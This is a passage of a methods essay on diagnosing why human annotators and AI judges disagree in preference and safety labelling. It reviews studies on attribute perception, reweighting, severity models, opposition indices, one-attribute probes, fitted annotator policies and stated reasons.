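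Another check gives more support to perception as a source of disagreement. Replacing a judge's attribute answers while keeping its weights cut the accuracy of the predicted verdicts from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing its weights with those of one other model, while keeping its answers, cut accuracy only to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements are not equally large, so the drops don't measure how much each source contributes. Still, the drops make it hard to treat the question of perception as settled.

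The researchers then kept each judge's attribute answers fixed and learned new weights for each dataset from part of its reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where every sampled pair had a plain preferred response and an elaborate rejected one. The new weights could fit that pattern, and agreement there rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

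Reweighting needs few labels. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges the researchers compared, though fine-tuning on the full data did better on three of them. The right weights depend heavily on whose labels one wants to match. Choosing the more verbose response agrees with the reference label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% of the time in another. A developer whose AI judges disagree with its annotators may therefore be able to fix part of the problem by reweighting, without changing how the judges assess each quality.

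### Seven human raters

Cao and colleagues also gave 23 pairs to seven people, who chose an overall winner and then answered two or three attribute questions. AI judges had disagreed on 21 of the pairs, and the other two were controls. On the 21 disputed pairs, two raters chose the same winner in 57.6% of comparisons and gave the same answer to an attribute question in 92.8%. Attribute agreement was 93.3% when the two raters chose the same winner and 89.9% when they did not.

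One user asked to be reminded in half an hour to buy milk. One response explained that the model had no concept of response time and offered help with setting an alarm, while the other promised to send the reminder. All seven raters said the first was more open about its limitations and the second was more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. On a question about choosing a stand mixer, the raters agreed completely on three attributes but split evenly on which response was better.

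These cases show that people can see the same qualities and still choose different winners, but not how often this happens. The researchers picked pairs that AI judges had already disagreed on and whose differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only a few attributes of each pair. Choosing attributes on which the responses plainly differ raises agreement. On the two controls, where everyone chose the same winner, attribute agreement was lower, at 84.7%. To estimate how common hidden consensus is among its own annotators, a developer would have to draw disputed pairs at random and ask the same attribute questions about all of them.

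### Where the consensus is weakest

Average agreement over 87 attributes can be high even when annotators disagree about the one that decides their votes. Suppose Ann and Ben compare two medical answers and agree on nine of ten attributes, but disagree about which answer gives the correct dose. Their attribute agreement is 90%, yet the dose may be the only reason they vote differently.

Something like this happened among the AI judges. The table gives some of Cao and colleagues' results for all 21 judges. The last column is the share of comparisons in which both judges gave a consistent answer.

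| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Both consistent, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Two judges agreed about verbosity and harmfulness almost as often when they chose different winners as when they chose the same one. Their agreement about correctness and accuracy was more than 20 points lower when they chose different winners, as one would expect if their verdicts differed because they disagreed about the facts. Correctness also had one of the largest fitted weights. The overall average understated this drop because it counted every usable comparison equally, and verbosity supplied more than four times as many comparisons as correctness.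 When judges chose different winners, their agreement averaged 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the most influence on verdicts and 87.1% for the quarter with the least.

Anchoring on the verdict could also explain the drop on correctness, especially since accuracy is close in meaning to "better". The human raters gave their verdicts first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. Separate requests only partly protect the AI judges, because a judge could still form an overall impression and answer from that. This bias would make people with different verdicts look further apart on attributes than they are, so it can't explain high agreement between people who chose different winners, but it could explain some of the low agreement on correctness. A developer can check for it by asking the attribute questions to a second group that never gives a verdict. For factual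 claims, it is better to look up the answer.

The rule about order is more suspect because it works in the opposite direction, raising measured agreement. When two judges chose different winners, both gave consistent answers for only 22.0% of attribute comparisons, and the researchers dropped the rest. Using only the first answer to each question lowers agreement to 78.5% for judges who chose the same winner and 69.5% for judges who chose different winners. On matched items, judges then agreed no more often on attributes (76.5%) than on verdicts (76.7%).

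Removing inconsistent answers is reasonable, but the researchers asked for each verdict in only one order, so they were comparing filtered attribute answers with unfiltered verdicts. A fairer test would collect attribute answers and verdicts in both orders. When the researchers kept "no clear difference" as a possible answer, agreement was lower for attributes (kappa 0.425) than for verdicts (kappa 0.491). If both judges saw a clear difference in a quality, they usually agreed on which response had more of it, but they often disagreed about whether there was a clear difference.

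### Whether a quality is present, and how strong it is

Asking which response has more of an attribute also does not measure how much more it has. When Ann and Ben differed only in perceived strength, she saw differences in usefulness and caution of (+2, −1) and he saw (+1, −2). Both would answer that A is more useful and B more cautious, so their attribute agreement would be 100% despite their opposite votes. If a developer fits weights to those answers, Ben will seem to care more about caution than Ann does, when he actually sees a larger difference in caution. Cao and colleagues asked their judges for the size of each difference but did not analyse the answers.

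Graded ratings can fill this gap. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) separates disagreement about whether an emotion is present in a text from disagreement about how strong it is. It uses BRIGHTER, a dataset in which between 5 and 30 people rated each of 5,655 English texts from 0 to 3 on six emotions. The same method works for caution or any other attribute that annotators can rate on a scale starting at zero.

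For presence, they treat every rating as either zero or above zero and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly people are divided. If p is the share of annotators who gave a rating above zero:

presence disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split in half. For strength, they set the zeros aside, take the average distance between every two remaining ratings, and divide by the largest distance possible. On a scale from 0 to 3, ratings above zero can differ by at most 2:

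strength disagreement = (average distance between non-zero ratings) / 2

They compute this only when at least three people gave a rating above zero. Suppose six annotators rate the caution in each of two responses:

| Ratings of caution | Variance | Presence disagreement | Strength disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

For the first response, p is one half, so presence disagreement is at its maximum, and the three people who saw any caution agree exactly on how much. For the second response, everyone saw some caution. Of the 15 possible pairs of ratings, nine differ by 2 and six don't differ, so the average distance is 18/15 = 1.2 and the strength disagreement is 0.6. Both responses have the same variance, so they can't be distinguished by variance alone.

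In the first case, half the annotators may regard "ask your pharmacist" as a stock phrase that doesn't count as caution, so the developer needs to ask what they think "caution" covers. In the second, the annotators agree that the phrase counts but disagree on how much caution it expresses, so examples of a 1 and a 3 would probably help more. Whether annotators see any caution also affects how to interpret their verdicts, because an annotator who sees none in either response will vote as if caution didn't matter, however much they value it.

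In BRIGHTER, Öhman and colleagues found that presence disagreement varied a lot by emotion, from 0.222 for anger to 0.457 for fear or anxiety. Strength disagreement varied much less, from 0.166 for happiness to 0.217 for sadness. The two measures use different units, so these figures don't show that presence causes more disagreement than strength. People were much more divided about whether a text expressed fear than about whether it expressed anger, but those who saw either emotion agreed about equally well on its strength. The line between the measures depends on how people use the bottom of the scale, because someone who notices a trace of fear and rounds it down to 0 counts as not having seen it.

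### Label breadth and category boundaries

Some projects ask annotators to tick labels such as "cautious", "evasive" or "preachy" instead of rating each attribute. Annotators can then differ just because some tick more labels than others. Öhman and colleagues measured this in GoEmotions, a dataset in which raters could choose among 27 emotions. For each of 76 raters, they compared the number of labels the rater chose with the average number that others chose for the same text. Half of the raters averaged between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more labels per text than the others. But one rater averaged nearly two extra labels per text, and the next highest averaged 0.71 extra. If such a rater ticks "evasive" and others don't, the rater may just be more willing to tick labels in general.

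The researchers also measured how often each rater chose both labels in a pair of neighbouring emotions for the same text, using six pairs such as anger and annoyance or sadness and grief. After they adjusted for breadth, individual raters still merged some pairs and kept others apart, so breadth doesn't explain all the differences between raters. These raters seem to draw the boundaries between particular categories in different places.

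Comparing choices within and between annotators helps find such boundaries. In a separate set of labels for Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, when one annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual. Both annotators combined the two labels more often than chance would predict, so the emotions seem to occur together. When the first annotator chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but each combined those two labels less often than chance would predict, so they were probably giving different names to the same thing. Similarly, if Ann ticks "cautious" where Ben ticks "evasive", and neither tends to tick both, the developer should suspect that they noticed the same feature and named it differently.

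Vote shares can't show any of this. Suppose one annotator ticks fear and anticipation, another ticks only fear, and a third ticks "no emotion". Fear gets two votes out of three and anticipation gets one. The shares are the same if two annotators tick only fear and the third ticks only anticipation, although fear and anticipation are now competing readings from different people.

Blank answers can also distort agreement scores. One of the Hemingway annotators labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, this annotator's agreement with a colleague was 0.08 when blanks counted as judgments and 0.39 when only the labelled passages were used. Even the higher figure may be misleading, because the other two annotators also agreed more on those passages.

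### Different uses of the same scale

People use graded scales differently, a problem that ticks and paired choices mostly avoid. Suppose Ann rates the caution of three responses 1, 2 and 3, and Ben rates them 3, 4 and 5. They agree perfectly about the order and the gaps, so the correlation between their ratings is 1. But they never give the same rating, and Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared distances between ratings, is 0. A constant shift between annotators lowers alpha but doesn't affect correlation, so a developer should report both.

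In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found severe disagreement among their own annotators. Eight AI models summed up Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated from 1 to 5 how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion. All three rated the same 290 sentences for all eight models, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlations between raters were about 0.17, which the researchers had at first reported as low but positive agreement, but alpha was 0.014. For one pair of raters with a correlation of 0.166, alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

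Part of the disagreement arose because one rater was far more generous than the others. But the correlation of 0.17 is low even though correlation ignores differences in generosity, so shifting everyone's ratings to the same average would not have produced much agreement. The raters also responded to different things, which such a correction would not change. One gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, another gave less than a tenth of a point more, and the third showed no reliable effect of length.

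Collecting more sentences would not have helped either. Sadab and Sakhawat wanted to rank the eight models, but the three annotators disagreed about the models more than the models differed from each other. Averaging over more sentences reduces random error, but not the annotators' individual leanings. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a ranking with a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators on the same 290 sentences, and that three annotators could never reach it with any number of sentences.

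The simplest protection is to compare two responses on the same attribute. If Ben adds two points to everything, the extra points cancel out when he compares A with B. This doesn't help if he also spreads his scores further apart than other annotators do, or if the developer needs to judge single responses, as in safety labelling.

### Correcting for severity

For single responses, the usual correction is a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others. The model estimates the harshness of each rater along with the quality of what they rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to AI models that rate hate speech. Adapted to ratings of caution, their formula is:

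log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = caution − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator gives rating k rather than the one just below it. "Caution" is how much caution the response shows, on a scale shared by all annotators. "Difficulty" is how hard it is to get a high rating on this question, "severity" is how reluctant this annotator is to give high ratings, and "threshold" is the extra difficulty of moving from one rating to the next.

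Suppose the caution, difficulty and threshold cancel out for some response. A lenient annotator with a severity of −1 then has log-odds of +1, or a 73% chance, of giving the higher of the two ratings. A strict annotator with a severity of +1 has a 27% chance. The model attributes this difference to the annotators and gives the response a single estimate of caution. This works only if the annotators have rated some of the same responses, or are linked through others who have.

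The same statistical model can also reveal faults in the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer ten questions about each of thousands of social media comments, on topics from disrespect to calls for genocide. On the question about violence, the AI models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently mean more violence. Some of the five answers needed merging, which a developer who looked only at alpha would have missed.

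A single severity figure per annotator can also be too crude. Here, severity means reluctance to call a comment hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median human. But when the researchers let each model's severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than their general severity predicted, and were generally more reluctant on dehumanization, violence and genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly stricter. The study covers only hate speech, mostly in English, so other attributes would need their own checks.

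Before relying on the estimates, a developer should check how well the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits separate models to human and AI ratings of summaries, examines the size of the prediction errors, whether the estimates reliably distinguish the summaries, and whether raters use all five points of the scale. The model's usual assumptions may also fail. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that common versions assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on whom or what they rate, or on how long they have been rating. Many also assume that all raters are equally consistent. Newer versions relax these assumptions but require estimating more quantities.

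If Ben rates caution lower than Ann on every response, he may use lower numbers for the same amount of caution, or he may see less of it. The model treats both as severity and removes them. That is fine if the developer wants the best single estimate for each response, but it can erase the difference in perception that the developer wants to diagnose. To help tell the two apart, the developer can have everyone rate a few reference responses with detailed descriptions of what makes them more or less cautious, or ask for a range instead of a single number so that doubtful cases stand out. If Ann and Ben accept the same description and still give different numbers, they probably use the scale differently.

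### Opposed camps or mere spread

Once scale use is under control, the shape of the remaining disagreement is informative. Ratings can spread out because a response is hard to judge, or because two groups see it in opposite ways. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose a simple measure of the second pattern, the Opposition Index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

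The three terms are the shares of annotators who gave low, high and middle ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 0 and 1 count as low, 2 as middle, and 3 and 4 as high. On a scale from 0 to 2, each rating is its own group. The index is 1 when half the annotators gave low ratings and half gave high ratings, and 0 when there are no low ratings or no high ratings.

Suppose ten annotators rate the caution of a response from 0 to 4. If five give it 1 and five give it 3, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the ratings are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the index is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. Both sets have an average of 2 and the same variance, but only the first contains two camps.

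One comment in the data that Zhang and Çöltekin used criticized men who call their girlfriends insulting names, and quoted the names. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. The researchers suggest that some people react to the offensive words and others to the critical intent. The annotators may have perceived different levels of offensiveness, or they may have counted different things towards the rating, and the index doesn't show which.

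It is also unreliable with few annotators, as Zhang and Çöltekin acknowledge. If four out of five people give a 0 and the fifth clicks 4 by accident, the index is already 0.4. It also misses a split between the middle and one end of the scale. Three ratings of 2 and three of 4 give an index of 0, although the annotators fall into two groups. A developer should therefore look at the ratings themselves and check whether the same people are on the same side across many responses.

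The index is most useful when a developer computes it both for the verdict, collected as a graded rating, and for each attribute, such as caution. If annotators split into the same two camps in their ratings of caution as in their verdicts, they likely disagree because they see different levels of caution in the response. If the camps appear only in the verdicts, the annotators may be weighing the same qualities differently, or one camp may be judging by a quality that nobody asked about.

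## Finding which considerations each annotator uses

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that Response B is more cautious, and Ann still votes for A. She may ignore caution, or she may give it some weight, but not enough to change her vote. Her votes on ordinary pairs can look the same either way. A developer can find out which is true by writing pairs of responses that differ only in caution.

### Changing one attribute at a time

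The developer starts with two equally useful responses, B being two points more cautious than A, and then widens the gap to four points. Because usefulness is tied, it drops out of the score. If Ann's weight on caution is 0.4, her score for A over B is 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8 on the narrow pair and 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6 on the wide one. The Bradley–Terry curve turns these scores into her chance of choosing B:

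| Ann's weight on caution | B more cautious by 2 | B more cautious by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 83% |

Widening the gap moves Ann towards B if she gives caution any positive weight, and has no effect on her if she ignores it. Health economists call ignoring an attribute "non-attendance". *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* points to growing evidence that people often consider only some attributes, although health economists usually assume that people trade off all of them.

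The developer learns very little from one answer, since someone choosing at random also picks B half the time. By a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power), the developer needs about 15 answers on different wide-gap pairs to distinguish a weight of 0.4 from zero, and nearly 200 for a weight of 0.1. The number needed depends on the weight's absolute size, not its share of the total. An annotator with weights of 4.5 on usefulness and 0.5 on caution has the same balance as one with 0.9 and 0.1, but chooses B 88% of the time on the wide pair. Wide gaps also help because people waver less when they see a clear difference, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found.

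If Ann's choices stay at 50%, the developer should ask her which response is more cautious. If she names B, she sees the difference but doesn't count it. If she can't tell, she doesn't see the difference. If she chooses B 50% of the time on the narrow pair but always on the wide one, that suggests she either applies a veto or notices the gap only once it is large. She may also count caution in medical answers but not in recipes, so the pairs should cover several topics.

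A language model can write the pairs. *PrefPalette* (2025) describes using Llama 3 405B to rewrite texts at different levels of one attribute while keeping the rest of the content fixed. But changing only one attribute is hard. Adding "ask your pharmacist first" to make a response more cautious also makes it longer, and some readers will find it more useful. The developer can ask a separate group whether the two versions are equally useful, and include control pairs in which the added sentence is just as long but unrelated to caution.

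### Fitting readable rules to existing labels

Probes only work if the annotators are still available and the developer has guessed which attribute to test. Oesterling and colleagues, at Apple and Harvard, developed Annotator Policy Models, which use safety labels the annotators have already given. Each model predicts one annotator's labels using weights or rules that a person can read.

To build a list of concepts, the researchers first had GPT-4o list every word or phrase relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software then compared each text with each concept and marked the concept as present or absent. A typical text contained about ten concepts.

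The researchers then fitted a model to each annotator's labels in one of two forms. The first is a logistic regression:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(constant + sum of the weights of the concepts present)))

No weight can be negative, because the researchers didn't want rules such as "safe if it mentions food". A text counts as safe unless the concepts in it have a high enough total weight. With GPT-4o as the annotator, the weights included 1.328 for weaponry, 1.193 for substances and 0.985 for drug consumption methods. If the constant were −2, for example, a text that mentions only weaponry would have a 34% chance of an unsafe label, and one that mentions both substances and drug consumption methods would have a 54% chance.

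The second form is a list of rules joined by "or", each made of one or more concepts joined by "and". Under GPT-4o's list, a text is unsafe if it contains weaponry, if it contains both substances and drug consumption methods, or if any of several other rules applies. To compare two annotators, the researchers remove the rules or concepts that the two annotators' models share and examine the rest.

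### How far to trust the fitted rules

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on differences they had planted. They told GPT-4o to label texts in the role of "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and of "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The concepts found only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those found only in Bob's were all about weapons. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because Alice and Bob disagreed about whole topics that the concept list covered well.

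They also tested whether the concepts affected an annotator's verdicts. GPT-4o edited texts that an AI annotator had labelled unsafe, removing or changing the concepts that the fitted model relied on, and the annotator then labelled the edited versions. Many labels changed to safe, and the fitted model's predictions matched the annotator's labels on most of the edited texts. Some edits were sensible, such as turning a bomb in a parcel into a gift. Others left dangerous instructions in place and added a note calling them fictional. GPT-4o as annotator then labelled these texts safe because of the note, not because the concept had been removed.

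The models' overall accuracy is more of a concern. On new texts from two datasets, they matched the labels of five AI annotators 71% to 83% of the time. They reached 91% only on the original human labels in BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, the models got 17% to 29% of an AI annotator's labels wrong, while any two of those annotators disagreed on only 10% to 20% of texts. Because the models make errors this often, a difference between two fitted models may come from those errors rather than from the annotators.

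Different rules can also fit the same labels about equally well. For the AI annotator Qwen3-4B, the rule list for BeaverTails doesn't mention weaponry. In the logistic regression fitted to the same labels, weaponry has the second-largest weight, 1.125, not far below GPT-4o's weight of 1.328. A developer who compared the rule lists would conclude that only GPT-4o considers weapons, while one who compared the regressions would conclude that both models do. The regression was slightly more accurate (76% against 73%), and the rule list caught only 47% of the texts that Qwen3-4B had labelled unsafe. In the rule lists for a second dataset, "vaccination" alone is enough for a text to be classified as unsafe. Vaccination probably stands in for something else in the few texts that mention it.

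It therefore makes sense to fit both forms and take seriously only the differences that appear in both. Even then, an annotator may use a concept that is missing from the fitted models, because both forms favour simple models and can drop a consideration that is rare or has a small weight. A developer who needs to know whether Ann ignores caution or gives it a little weight still has to use probes.

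### What the method suggested about 123 human raters

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people, using *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the United States each rated 350 conversations where someone was trying to provoke a chatbot. They made a new list of 54 concepts for this data, including what the user was doing ("seeking validation or permission") and what the chatbot was doing ("changing the subject"). They fitted a rule list to each rater's ratings and compared it with one fitted to labels from safety experts.

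Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply, so Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding. The task may have encouraged it, because Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as being about whether "the conversation" contained harmful content, even though the screen highlighted the last reply.

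Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some also objected to friendly follow-up questions on harmful topics, which can invite the user to continue. The experts had labelled these responses safe, but the guidelines did not clearly cover either kind.

The researchers compared demographic groups by fitting one rule list to the majority label within each group. Millennials had a rule that Generation X and older raters lacked, which covered conversations where the user makes a false claim and the chatbot responds kindly, then changes the subject. In one such conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. College-educated raters had a distinct rule that applied when a chatbot suggested tea for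 a cough. They labelled this unsafe, while raters with less education labelled it safe.

The researchers checked how much of the disagreement between two groups these distinctive rules could explain:

share explained = (conversations where only A's distinctive rules apply) / (all conversations that A labels unsafe and B labels safe)

The numerator counts only conversations that are also in the denominator. If group A objects to 20 conversations that group B accepts, and A's distinctive rules are the only ones that apply to 8 of them, the share is 0.4. The share was low in some comparisons, such as White raters against other groups, where the distinctive rules were often just another way to describe conversations that both groups had labelled unsafe. The researchers do not claim that group membership caused any of the differences. With only 350 conversations, a rule may also depend on very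 few of them, so it is safer to treat these group differences as leads to follow up.

Comparing raters with the experts in this way also misses much of the disagreement, because it finds only rules that a rater has and the experts lack, which are the places where the rater is stricter. Aroyo and colleagues report that the experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts labelled it unsafe although the majority had accepted it, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer should therefore run the comparison in both directions.

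Aroyo and colleagues asked raters 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater's overall label for a conversation was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them. If Ann and Ben's overall labels differ, they must have answered at least one question differently, and the developer can look up which before fitting any rules. Aroyo and colleagues also dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. This screening should come before fitting rules, because the method will fit rules to careless labels too.

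### From a fitted rule to a source of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues sort their findings into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. We can't tell from a fitted rule which of these causes is responsible, or which of the three sources it affects, but we can use the rule to help decide what to ask next.

| Pattern in the labels | Category | Possible source | Follow-up |
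|---|---|---|---|
| The rater objects to a safe reply because the user said something harmful | Operational failure | Considerations: the rater counts the user's words | Explain the task again and repeat the item |
| The rater objects when the chatbot changes the subject | Policy ambiguity | Considerations, if only some raters think a chatbot must correct the user; perceived strength, if only some take the reply as agreement; weights, if all mind but to different degrees | Ask whether the reply accepts the user's claim, then whether that matters |
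| One group objects to casual health suggestions | Value pluralism | Perceived strength, if the groups see different amounts of risk; considerations or weights, if they see the same risk | Ask both groups how risky the advice is |

A rater might also know that only the reply counts but believe that this is the wrong way to judge a conversation. The label would be the same, but explaining the task again wouldn't change it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism also overlap, since clarifying vague guidelines often means choosing between values.

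The biggest limitation is that every annotator's model uses the same machine-made record of which concepts are present. The researchers wanted this record to be factual, so that any differences between models would come from how annotators combine the concepts. But annotators can also perceive the concepts differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a reply is unsafe if it brushes off a worried user. The software marks ten replies as "changing the subject". Ann finds all ten dismissive, and Ben finds none of them so. Ann's model will contain the rule "changing the subject means unsafe" and Ben's won't, even though Ann and Ben apply the same standard and differ only in what they perceive.

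Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by having each judge compare the responses on every attribute. A developer who already has fitted rules needs far fewer judgments. Where Ann's and Ben's rules differ, the developer can show both of them a few of the texts and ask whether the concept is present. If their answers differ, the apparent difference in rules is at least partly a difference in whether they see the concept in the text. The concepts are also only present or absent, so a passing mention of a drug counts the same as detailed instructions for taking it.

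### Asking annotators what they considered

An interview can uncover considerations that nobody had listed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and other problems. They used eight five-point scales and still agreed poorly, even after a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening".

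On boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A used 3, 4 and 5, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. The interviews suggest that the two raters used "boundaries" for different considerations, rather than that C was a harsher marker. C gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Correcting for severity would therefore have hidden the disagreement.

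Jafari and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer may discourage a person from seeking help. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about the user's life. These outlooks are plausible, but only one psychiatrist held each, so the study can't separate them from personal habits. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so we don't know whether they would give the same ratings again.

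Some of the ratings are hard to interpret even with the interviews, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. C gave the highest scores on both, so it is unclear whether C saw the most harm or the least.

Written comments are cheaper than interviews and can cover far more people. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who judged the safety of AI-generated images. Many judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". DICES raters seem to have done something similar when they judged the user's words, but in this study the comments show it directly.

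Image quality was another consideration the task hadn't mentioned. One person took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a different distorted face as a harmless glitch. Annotators also differed in whose harm they considered. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated images an average of 0.36 points more harmful to others than to themselves, and women 0.22 points. If the task had asked only "How harmful is this?", some people might have answered for themselves and others for the public.

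Annotators' comments can sometimes show whether they perceived an item differently or used different considerations. For a picture made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", one annotator wrote that it showed a man covered in blood. Another noted that it was supposed to be paint but warned that some people could see it as violent. If both had labeled the picture "violent", the labels alone would not show that the first saw violence while the second considered how other people might react.

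Comments don't represent everyone equally, though. Annotators commented on only 16.8% of the items they rated, and a third never commented. A developer can't conclude that someone ignored image quality just because they didn't mention it.

### When stated reasons are reliable

People can give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu describes a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. The shoppers cited differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position. Wu's own annotators likewise justified responses they had rejected, though some of their reasons still matched their original choice.

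AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only a choice, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. But *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found that models can report real influences on their choices. The researchers trained language models to choose according to random weights that never appeared in the training text, and the models could then report those weights fairly well. Further training made their reports more accurate.

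Some research also suggests that people can report how they weigh considerations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or between films that differed on nine attributes, then said how much each attribute had mattered. Within each person, the reported weights correlated with those estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and most of them could say which. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen them all, which suggests that participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

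But the homes differed on attributes that the researchers had defined in advance. A chatbot response is a block of text, and annotators have to work out for themselves what is good or bad about it. Self-knowledge can also be much weaker in other settings. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the importance parents gave each attribute correlated only 0.39 on average with the weights estimated from their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) likewise found that people's reasons for choosing a chatbot response reflected the qualities they perceived more than measurable features such as length.

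Stated reasons are therefore useful for suggesting considerations to test. For instance, if Rater C's explanation is right, the 28 responses that did not get a 2 for boundaries should mostly be the ones that remind users they are talking to an AI. A developer could check this in the existing data. For a stronger test, the developer could add such a reminder to some of the other responses and ask both psychiatrists to rate them again. If the explanation is right, C's marks should rise sharply, while A's should hardly change for responses that already recommend professional help.

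## Estimating how annotators weigh considerations

Suppose the probes show that Ann and Ben both consider usefulness and caution, and that both can tell which response has more of each. If they still vote differently, they probably weigh the two differently. The developer could ask them how much each consideration matters to them, but a formula with weights fitted to people's past judgments often predicts their next judgments better than one using the weights they report. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which university faculty assigned salaries to 175 profiles of colleagues. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each fact in a profile. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted new salary decisions better than the stated weights.

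### Reading weights from judgments

This method is called policy capturing, or judgment analysis. A "policy" here is a person's own way of judging, which may differ from the developer's written rules. Christal and Bottenberg first used the name in the early 1960s, according to the Brunswik Society (2022). The method goes back to 1955, when Kenneth Hammond studied ten clinical psychologists who had estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. Hammond used regression to work out how each psychologist had used the four features (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, *Brunswik's Lens Model*, 2025).

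To estimate an annotator's weights, the developer needs a value for each attribute in each pair and a rating of how strongly the annotator prefers A. The developer then fits a separate regression for each annotator, using the weighted sum from the three-source model plus a constant. The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared residuals, which are the gaps between the actual and predicted ratings. If Ann's preference for A rises by 0.6 points whenever A gains a point of usefulness and nothing else changes, her fitted weight on usefulness is 0.6. If annotators only vote for A or B, the developer can instead fit a logistic regression, which passes the same sum through the Bradley–Terry curve.

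The fit also produces a multiple correlation, R, between the annotator's actual ratings and those the weights predict. In another study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 insurance managers judged 200 case files for hiring, each with 66 pieces of information. R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 after cross-validation, which tests weights on cases not used to fit them. Weighted sums therefore described the managers' judgments moderately well, even though the managers presumably didn't calculate such sums in their heads.

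### Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average

Many annotators judge too few items for a separate regression to be reliable. Partial pooling deals with this by mixing each annotator's own estimate with the group average:

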